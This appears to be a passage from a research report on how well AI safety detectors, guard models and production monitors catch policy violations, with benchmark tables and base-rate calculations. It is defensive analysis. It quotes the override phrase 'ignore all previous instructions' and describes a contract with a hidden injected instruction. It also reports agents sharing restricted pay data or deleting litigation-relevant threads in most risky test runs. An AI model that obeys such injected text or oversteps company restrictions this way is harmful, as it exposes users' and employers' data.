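RE-MOAT raised 23 flags on the 77,974 Hugging Face files in the table above, and its developers confirmed all of them by hand. Finding no false alarms in that many files puts an upper bound of about 0.004% on the false-alarm rate, which is much stronger evidence than MODELSHIELD's 252 files provide. However, the team had excluded another 10,815 files, 12% of those it collected, because they needed extra software, and models with unusual requirements may well be the most likely to cause false alarms.

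That scan also covered only loading. The MODELSHIELD paper classifies 19 of its 41 malicious models as attacking during inference, so a loading-only scan would miss them. The true number may be slightly lower, because the published call record for one of the 19 shows the attack starting during loading.

### Sandbox tests and production monitoring

All three scanners are built to test a file before anyone deploys it. A sandbox contains no real data, so a successful attack does little damage. But the test lasts seconds and uses made-up input, so it may never trigger a payload that depends on a particular input, a delay or software that the sandbox lacks.

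Monitoring a production server covers real inputs for as long as the model runs. It also puts real data at risk, since a monitor that recognises theft by its last step sends an alert after the data has gone. Malicious activity is also harder to distinguish from legitimate activity. A server receives requests over the network, writes logs and may fetch documents, so actions that are suspicious in a sandbox can be routine there.

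RE-MOAT records system calls with a debugging feature that interrupts the program at every call. Digregorio and colleagues think their allowlist would also work in production, but they recommend using a recording method with less overhead there, such as eBPF. Security products such as Falco and Sysdig already monitor servers with eBPF, though they do not distinguish between loading a model and running it. The calculations in inference make no system calls, so the overhead of tracing depends little on the model's size.

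The published overheads look acceptable. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of 54 studies, reports overheads between 1.1% and 8.6%, with a median of 2.4%. *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used eBPF to trace a running language-model engine with less than 4% overhead, although its purpose was to find performance problems. *AgentSight* (2025), which applies eBPF to AI agents, argues that the method is safe for production because the kernel checks in advance that each eBPF program will finish and not corrupt memory.

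Older servers may not support the necessary features. According to the review, Linux versions common in production, such as kernels 5.4 and 4.18, lag two to four years behind. MODELSHIELD ran on a newer kernel, 5.15.

None of these studies measured how many malicious models a monitor catches on a production inference server, or how often it raises false alarms there. A company that wants those figures would have to run a monitor in log-only mode on its own servers and review the flags. To estimate the miss rate, it would also need to plant harmless test payloads.

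## Which violations are caught reliably, and which are missed?

Detectors work best when all the evidence is in the text or image they examine, and worst when a violation depends on a fact stored somewhere else. For example, a pattern rule could find a payment-card number in the analyst's email to the finance team, and a guard model could recognise a threat. Neither could detect that the recipient left the company last week, because the email doesn't contain that fact.

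Malicious model files need their own scanners, and misuse spread over many sessions may leave too little evidence in any one item to flag.

### Card numbers, keys and abuse images

A pattern rule catches every item that has the form it searches for, so its miss rate depends on how much of the forbidden material has that form. Card numbers and many access keys have a fixed form, but most passwords do not. Even a rule for a fixed form raises false alarms. A card-number rule that tests only length and checksum will flag about 10% of unrelated 16-digit reference numbers, because that share of random digit strings passes the checksum.

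Hash matching is similarly reliable for images already on its list, but it finds nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company uses hash matching to find images listed by its own safety team or by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and a Thorn classifier to look for new abuse images among uploads. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points outside developers to the same two kinds of tool.

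In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for new abuse images, including AI-generated ones, which gives each image a risk score to help reviewers decide what to look at first. OpenAI said early internal evaluations found that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while identifying roughly the same number of abusive images as the existing system (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*). It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the 48% cut, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

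El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts on production images as new abuse material. If both figures describe the same images, the existing system's precision was about 37%.

None of these figures is a miss rate. Both systems may overlook the same abusive images, and comparing their results would not reveal it. Outsiders can do little to check, because US law forbids possessing such material. OpenAI notes that this ban makes it illegal to test AI models even with simulated material.

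### Harm that is visible in the text

Guard models are good at recognising blatant requests for weapons instructions or encouragement of self-harm, but much less consistent on ordinary conversation. *OpenGuardrails* reports that Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests and 51.3 on ToxicChat. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 prompts, all plainly harmful, so false alarms cannot lower the score, and 98.0 means that the model caught 96 of them. Most ToxicChat queries are harmless, so false alarms can lower the score there.

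Developers' own tables may favour their own models. The researchers behind *TRACE*, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guards built by other organisations. They used 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and 5,000 sets of replies with the reasoning that the answering model wrote first. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the guards. (PolyGuard is a guard model and has no connection with the benchmark Poly-Guard discussed below.)

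| Guard | Prompts | Replies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 60.5 | 57.9 | 59.0 |

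F1 scores are easy to overrate when a test set contains many violations. About 57% of the prompts in *TRACE* are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of about 73, higher than Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma got. These two models' low scores probably come from missed violations. In the comparison in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful replies.

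Most guards performed worse on replies than on prompts, and worse still on reasoning. A model's reasoning can include harmful instructions even when its final reply refuses the request, so an operator that shows reasoning to users has to inspect it separately. Two of the four models that produced the replies had been altered to stop them refusing, which makes harmful replies far more common in this test than in ordinary traffic. The labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of three language models.

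The scores for replies do agree with other results. *TRACE* reports 81.4 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 83.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while Lenin and colleagues report averages of 80.9 and 83.6 over six English test sets.

A reviewer still has to find the offending passage. When *TRACE* asked the guards to quote the words that justified their verdicts, the best guard scored below 15 out of 100 for matching the reference evidence.

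### Results by category

A guard's average score can hide categories in which it catches almost nothing. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies and laws, generated matching pairs of violating and harmless texts, and tested 19 guards on them. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study. The table shows the percentage of violations that five of the guards caught.

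| Guard | Social messaging | Data protection (GDPR) | Finance | Code generation | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion parameters | 81.6 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 90.2 | 77.1 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 14.7 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 46.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

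Azure looks for harms such as hate and violence, which a text about insider trading need not contain, so its zeros don't mean that the product is broken. But a bank could not use Azure's flags to detect breaches of its trading rules.

A high figure in this table can also be misleading. WildGuard caught 90.2% of the data-protection violations, but its F1 score was only 66.4. The data set contains about as many harmless texts as violations, so these two figures mean that WildGuard also flagged roughly four in five of the harmless texts.

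The differences are just as large within one platform's rules. On Instagram's policies, all the guards together averaged an F1 score of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Part of the gap may arise because hate speech is usually visible in the words themselves, whereas misrepresentation depends on who the user really is.

A newer version of a guard may get better at detecting one category and worse at another. Llama Guard's F1 score for misinformation on Instagram rose from 4.5 in the first version to 69.2 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth.

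A guard with poor general results can still suit a particular use. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3%. The paper measured each guard together with the model behind it, so the model may account for some of the harmful queries blocked.

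Part of the variation comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as violations, and a loose mode, which does not. In the *OpenGuardrails* table, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test set, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. The averages in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy than those averages.

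### Results by language

Scores differ moderately among widely used languages. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 80.4 and 86.3 on all ten languages listed, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. In *TRACE*, every guard except Llama Guard 4 scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The two sets contain different prompts, so the Chinese set may just have been easier.

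Accuracy falls much further in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions written by 155 experts, such as health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries. Language models turned these into written policies and conversations that either obeyed or broke them. Google Translate then produced versions in African languages, ten of which are in the final test. The table shows F1 scores.

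| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

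CultureGuard, Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard use built-in categories, so the test measured them against policies they do not apply. For these models, the change in score between columns is more informative than the score.

Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better when the policy stayed in English, and the larger one scored 30 points lower when the policy was translated. DynaGuard did better with the translated policy. A company that monitors several languages would need to test its own guard with both English and translated policies.

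Translation errors may explain some of the fall. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded pairs with low automatic quality scores, but native speakers checked only 20 pairs in each of four languages to set the cut-off. Results also varied among the African languages. When everything was translated, the tested models misjudged 24% of the Swahili items and 44% of those in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. A detector could therefore flag Nyanja speakers less often just because it is less accurate in their language.

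### Requests that depend on who is asking

Like a probe, a text detector cannot distinguish a security engineer from a thief who types the same request.

The good cyber security results in *Poly-Guard* do not contradict this. Kang and colleagues made each harmless text by rewriting a harmful one to give it a legitimate purpose, so the difference in purpose is visible in the text. Real requests often don't state their purpose, which may be why Google DeepMind's selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both raised more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary prompts.

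A longer conversation may show more of the user's purpose. Of the 14 guards that Kang and colleagues compared on cyber security, 13 scored higher on conversations than on single statements or requests. But users can claim any purpose. Account records are more dependable evidence, for instance of whether the operator has verified the customer as a security firm or whether a contract authorises the test.

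This also limits what a benchmark can measure. If people label such requests from the text alone, a detector's score only measures how well the detector agrees with their guesses about the users. To find the real miss rate, an operator has to investigate a sample of accounts.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Indirect prompt injection is hard to recognise by wording, because an attack may look like an ordinary instruction. "Send the renewal terms to this address" is legitimate when an analyst types it, but it is an attack when a supplier has hidden it in a contract that her AI assistant will read. A detector therefore needs information about where the text came from.

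Knowing where an instruction came from is not always enough to tell whether it is an attack. Harmless documents often contain instructions, such as "return the signed form to the legal department", and a security manual may quote an attack to explain it. The detector needs the user's request, as well as the document and its origin, to determine whether following the instruction would make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.

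Detectors that rely on wording make predictable mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a sample of its guard's errors and found that phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag even when the rest of the prompt was harmless. A security manual that quotes such a phrase would probably be flagged too. These detectors can also miss an attack written as a polite business request, because it contains no such phrase.

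Published detection rates can hide this weakness. One test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) has 156 Russian requests, all of them injection attempts. A detector that flagged everything would catch all 156, so the set cannot measure how often a guard raises false alarms. The paper therefore reports only the share caught for this and other attack-only sets. The set also consists of requests rather than retrieved documents, so a good result would be little evidence that a guard could catch one hostile line on page 30 of a contract.

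A realistic test would include harmless documents containing ordinary instructions and quoted attacks. It would also give the detector labels showing which text came from the user and which came from outside. A buyer should ask a vendor for the false positive rate on such documents before comparing detection rates.

A checker can still catch the attack at the tool call, even if it did not recognise the hidden instruction. For example, it can stop the assistant from sending a contract to an address that the user never mentioned. To do this, it needs access to the user's request and to the company's rules on permitted recipients.

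### Violations that depend on facts outside the text

An action can break a rule even when the user is honest and all the visible text is harmless. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and HR may see. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing mentions the restriction, so the assistant shares all three.

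The researchers, from the software company Atlassian, built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 similar cases in which the action was allowed. The risky cases include writing to someone who has left the company, deleting a message thread that a lawsuit depends on, and sending outsiders a summary based partly on an internal report. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked through all 120 cases with email and file-sharing tools. Human reviewers judged what each model had done.

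The models committed a violation in 286 of the 300 runs of risky cases, or 95.3%. The researchers had instructed them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate.

In a second test, the instructions also contained the company's general rules, but still not the facts about particular people and files. Violations fell to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 54 violations to 15, and GPT-5.4 nano only from 59 to 51. Violations in the 300 runs of allowed cases hardly changed, at 18 before and 17 after. The published tables do not show how often the models refused allowed actions, so some of the improvement may come from the models becoming more cautious overall.

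Wu and Gong then tested two checkers on the runs without the rules. The first searched the visible content for amounts of money, low percentages, and words such as "salary" or "breach". The second, Sentinel, had a complete record of the company's contacts, documents, projects and groups, including the restrictions on each.

| Checker | Violations caught, of 304 | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
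|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in visible content | 122 | 182 | 5 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel, with the missing facts | 267 | 37 | 5 | 93.0% |

The pattern checker's flags were 96% correct, but it missed 60% of the 304 violations (286 from risky cases and 18 from allowed ones). Wu and Gong acknowledge that it is much simpler than commercial data-loss prevention software. A better text classifier would probably catch more, but it could not detect a restriction that is missing from the text.

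Sentinel simulates each action before it happens. Suppose an agent has read a partner brochure and an internal financial report, and proposes to email a summary to an outside partner. Sentinel adds two links to a copy of the company's records, one from each document to the recipient, then checks the updated copy against seven rules. The brochure may go to partners, but the report may not leave the company, so Sentinel blocks the email, even though reading either document was harmless by itself. The check takes less than a thousandth of a second.

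Of the 37 misses, 24 were in risky cases, mostly involving valuable records or information gathered over a session. The other 13 were in cases designed to be safe, where a model did something the researchers had not expected. In ten of the 37, Sentinel asked the user for clarification, which Wu and Gong counted as a miss because Sentinel had not stopped the action itself. The paper is inconsistent about whether asking about an allowed action counts as a false alarm, so Sentinel may interrupt harmless work more often than the five false alarms suggest.

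These results show that a checker can detect such violations once it has the facts, but a company should expect a lower catch rate. The same researchers wrote the cases, the categories and the rules, and they gave Sentinel perfect records. When they deleted contacts and documents at random, the share of violations caught fell almost in proportion. With nothing deleted, the catch rate in this experiment was 100% rather than 88%, apparently because it used the 60 risky cases as designed instead of what the models did.

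| Share of records kept | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

The last 20% depend only on where the session began, for example in an internal channel. Deleting the record of one frequently used outside contact lowered the share caught by 23 percentage points. Removing every label marking a person or document as internal or external lowered the share to 40%, while removing the lists of permitted audiences lowered it only to 90%. A company with limited time should therefore start with the internal and external labels.

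Sentinel examines only tool calls, so it would miss a confidential figure that the assistant wrote directly in its reply.

The table below covers each class of violation. Its ratings concern detection of ordinary violations, without users who deliberately try to evade the detector.

| Violation | Best inspection point | Strength of evidence | Main cause of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers and keys | prompt, output and tool call | strong for listed forms, because the match is exact | secrets without a fixed form |
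| Known abuse images | uploads and generated images | good for listed images, though OpenAI gives no miss rate | images not on the list |
| New abuse images | uploads and generated images | limited to the developer's own evaluations | unknown |
| Harm visible in the text | prompt, and reply together with its prompt | good in English, weaker in languages with little training data | categories or languages the guard handles poorly |
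| Requests that depend on the user | prompt, with account records | weak | the text does not show who is asking or why |
| Instructions hidden in documents | retrieved document with its source, then tool call | weak where tests contain only attacks | judging wording without the source or the user's request |
| Breaches that depend on outside facts | tool call, checked against company records | moderate, from one controlled benchmark | missing or outdated records |

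## How many flags are false alarms, and what do they say about the true number of violations?

When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the detector catches nearly every violation and seldom flags harmless exchanges. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of the number of violations. An organisation can get a much better estimate by labelling a random sample of its traffic, including exchanges the detector did not flag.

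### Ten million exchanges

Suppose a company's assistant handles 10 million exchanges a month, and 1 in 10,000 violates the policy. The detector catches 90% of violations and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. There are 1,000 violations, of which it flags 900. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless exchanges, which is 9,999. Precision is

900 / (900 + 9,999) = 8.3%.

The table repeats the calculation for a detector that catches just as many violations but raises half as many false alarms.

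| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| All flags | 10,899 | 5,900 |
| Flag rate | 0.109% | 0.059% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 15.3% |

Catching every violation would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, because it would add just 100 true flags and leave all 9,999 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. The base rate matters just as much. At a company where 1 exchange in 1,000 is a violation, the original detector would have a precision of 47%.

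A precision of 8% can still be useful. Reviewers would find 900 violations by reading about 11,000 exchanges instead of 10 million. At three minutes each, the review would take about 545 hours, and in eleven out of twelve of those exchanges the user would have done nothing wrong.

### Rates on real traffic

Most published rates from real traffic are flag rates or refusal rates, because a false positive rate requires someone to review the flags.

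Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. An earlier prototype, designed to put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later system, built with the improved method but a different constitution, refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues call the 44% and 1.74% false positive rates, which is accurate only if nearly all the refused conversations were harmless.

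Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 system had a flag rate of 0.05% in its shadow deployment. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, but it could have been much lower. At that flag rate, the 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 flags. If 900 of them were correct, precision would be 18% and the false positive rate would be 0.041%, but if all 5,000 were correct, the false positive rate would be zero.

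Flag rates also differ between public test data and production. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries.

Some published catch rates measure agreement between two detectors. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess a large share of its conversations for signs of harm just after replying. This monitoring doesn't block anything. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it flags 78% of the conversations that a costlier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for violations that both detectors miss, and some of the other 22% may be the costlier classifier's false alarms. If 78% were the true catch rate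 and 1% the true false positive rate, precision in the ten-million example would be under 1%.

### Why test sets make detectors look more precise

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of violations than real traffic. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The team set every filter to its strictest level, then ran 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had previously worked against a model. Testing finished before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed since.

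The input filters blocked between 0.1% and 13.1% of the harmless prompts. The last column of the table applies each filter's error rates to the ten-million example.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 violation in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 98% | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 47% | 0.07% |

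On real traffic with so few violations, about 65 of every 66 flags from Platform 2 would be wrong, even though it looks excellent in the test. Platform 1's false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because one false alarm in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.56%.

The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Of the 131 that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. A company whose staff send neither kind of prompt would probably see far fewer false alarms than in the test, and a software company might see more.

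A test with no false alarms is good evidence of a low false positive rate only if the test was large. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in tests on synthetic prompts and flagged nothing by mistake. To establish with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, or about 30,000 to establish that it is below 0.01%.

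### Several detectors at once

Operators often run more than one detector on the same exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers working simultaneously, each looking for a specific type of harm. If any one of them can raise a flag, their false alarms add up. For k independent detectors with the same false positive rate f, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

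Five detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with independent errors, have a combined rate of 0.499%, or almost 50,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges. If only one of the five looks for the kind of violation in question, there are still only 900 true flags, and precision falls to 1.8%. Detectors that tend to flag the same harmless exchanges would raise fewer false alarms in total, but the combined rate can't be lower than the worst single detector's rate.

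A cascade that flags only when both stages agree produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The security blog mbgsec (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for a two-stage classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real traffic (10,000 items) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overeager actions (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
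| Miss rate, synthetic data theft (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%.

A session can contain many queries, so the same detector has a much higher rate per session than per query. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, flag a request, the system may switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback, so less than 5% do. If every session had 20 queries with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, roughly five times the 0.05% rate per query. Different models, policies and users could explain the remaining gap.

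### Estimating violations from the flag rate

If an organisation knows its detector's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the base rate. Flags come from violations that the detector catches and from harmless exchanges that it flags by mistake. With θ for the base rate, r for the share of violations caught and f for the false positive rate,

flag rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

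θ = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

In the example, the flag rate is 10,899 in 10 million, or 0.10899%, so

θ = (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%.

This is the correct answer, 1 in 10,000. But it depends on knowing the false positive rate exactly. If the company believed the rate was 0.09%, it would calculate

θ = (0.10899% − 0.09%) / (90% − 0.09%) = 0.021%,

or about 2,100 violations instead of 1,000. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, the formula would give minus 112 violations. A mistake about the share caught does much less damage. With 80% in place of 90%, the estimate would be 1,125.

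Reviewers would have to label about 380,000 harmless exchanges to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points. Even then, when violations are rare, the estimated violation rate could be anywhere from below zero to double the true rate. Correcting for false alarms works well when violations are common. If 5% of exchanges were violations, using a false positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% would change the estimate only from 5% to 5.01%.

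Both error rates also have to be measured on traffic similar to the traffic they are used to correct. A catch rate measured on ordinary violations will be too high for users who deliberately evade the detector, so the corrected total will undercount their violations.

### Labelling a sample that includes unflagged exchanges

The alternative is to draw a random sample from all the traffic and label it. A simple random sample doesn't depend on the detector, but in the example, 10,000 labelled exchanges would contain one violation on average. A weighted sample includes more of the suspicious exchanges, and the estimate corrects for this by counting each exchange that had probability p of being drawn as 1/p exchanges.

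Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged exchanges. They find about 83 violations, each representing 10.9, so they estimate about 900 in total among the flagged exchanges. They also label 9,000 of the 9,989,101 unflagged exchanges, each representing 1,110. Because all the unflagged exchanges together contain only 100 violations, the reviewers will probably find none and put the overall total at about 900. They have a 9% chance of finding at least one, and a single find would add 1,110 to the estimate. The company can reduce this element of luck by using the detector's score instead of its yes-or-no result to sample heavily just below the threshold, where missed violations are more likely.

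Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used a method of this kind every day for over a year. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, the company wants to know what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant),

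where the risk score comes from the existing detectors and the constant gives every item some chance of selection. If Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

sum of (views × Y / p) / sum of (views / p).

For a private exchange with an assistant, the number of views would simply be 1.

The risk score affects which items are labelled, but dividing by p keeps it from biasing the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a badly degraded score left the average estimate within 0.3% of the truth, though the margin of error grew by 63%. On real Pinterest traffic, samples drawn using the score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, because a few rarely drawn items then dominate it. When the simulation used the fourth power of the score, the margin of error nearly tripled.

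A language model given the policy does most of the labelling, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure internally, the model's results must match the majority vote of three human reviewers within set limits. Afterwards, people keep checking a random part of each sample. The table compares labellers with a single human reviewer, using policy experts' labels as the correct answers. All figures are differences in percentage points.

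| Labeller | Policy area | F1 score | Share of violations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | A | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Majority of three people | B | +2.7 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three model verdicts | A | −1.8 | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three model verdicts | B | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Dobi and colleagues conclude that the automated system performs on par with human review. Their conclusion fits area B better than area A, where the models' catch rate was five points lower than the human reviewer's. Individual models varied more. Claude Opus 4.6's catch rate there was 14 points lower than the human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher.

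The labeller also produces false positives, so the base-rate problem applies to it too. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, the measured share is 90% too high, even if the labeller also misses a tenth of violations. In the ten-million example, where violations are ten times rarer, the same labeller's count would be about 11 times the true number.

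Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large this error is. The single reviewer's false positive rate in area A must have been at least 2.7%, since the models' vote lowered it by that much, but the expert-labelled set probably contains many borderline items. Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the labeller's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's disagreement with human reviewers approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. A company with very rare violations could have people check every item the model flags, which is far less work than checking the whole sample.

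### False trends

Changes in the number of flags are as hard to interpret as the number itself. If violations in the example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, flags would rise by only 8%, from 10,899 to 11,798. If a better detector halved the false positive rate, flags would fall by 46% even if nobody's conduct changed.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks, or switches to a weaker model, by about 85% in testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. To a customer who used fallbacks to monitor staff, misuse would seem to drop sharply even if their behavior had not changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*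 reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer within days.

The cybersecurity figure also reflects a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the company's new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities. Flags on such requests were arguably correct under the old rules, so anyone comparing the two periods has to judge both by the same policy.

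A change in traffic can have as large an effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI, a testing company, counted refusals as failures. The model must have refused at least about 38% of the questions. If only 0.1% of the exchanges in the example were replaced by questions like these, and the detector flagged 38% of them, the total number of flags would rise by about 35%.

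Flags can also go unrecorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting at Anthropic that turned off both the blocking and the logging of biological-weapons flags for contractors. The company later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, whose work may well include testing the safeguards. The original log would have shown none of these flags, though many of them probably have an innocent explanation.

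An operator can tell whether a change in flags comes from a new detector or from a change in behaviour by running the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a while. Pinterest does this whenever it updates its risk score, and it also relabels older samples when a policy changes. Labelling more items has limited benefit, because Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day changes in the estimates for many policy areas come mainly from ambiguous cases and shifts in topic, which a larger sample does not remove.

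### Detecting drift without labels

A detector can also become less accurate without any change in its flag rate. If a new kind of harmful request gets past it, those exchanges look harmless in the log. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose noticing this by estimating how often the detector's verdicts are wrong.

The method trains a separate probe for each of the guard model's verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict flags something harmless. Each probe uses the guard model's activations to estimate the probability that the verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. The probes need labelled examples only for training, not for monitoring. The software counts the apparent errors of each type and raises an alarm if either count stays above its usual level.

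Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 by adding items from ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on, one category at a time. The added items' share of traffic rose gradually from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 of these runs, at a median share of 11.5%, but also in 14 of 90 runs where the traffic had not changed. A simpler monitor that tracks the distribution of the guard's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. A share of 11.5% is more than 1,000 times the base rate in the ten-million example, so neither monitor has been shown to detect a doubling of rare violations.

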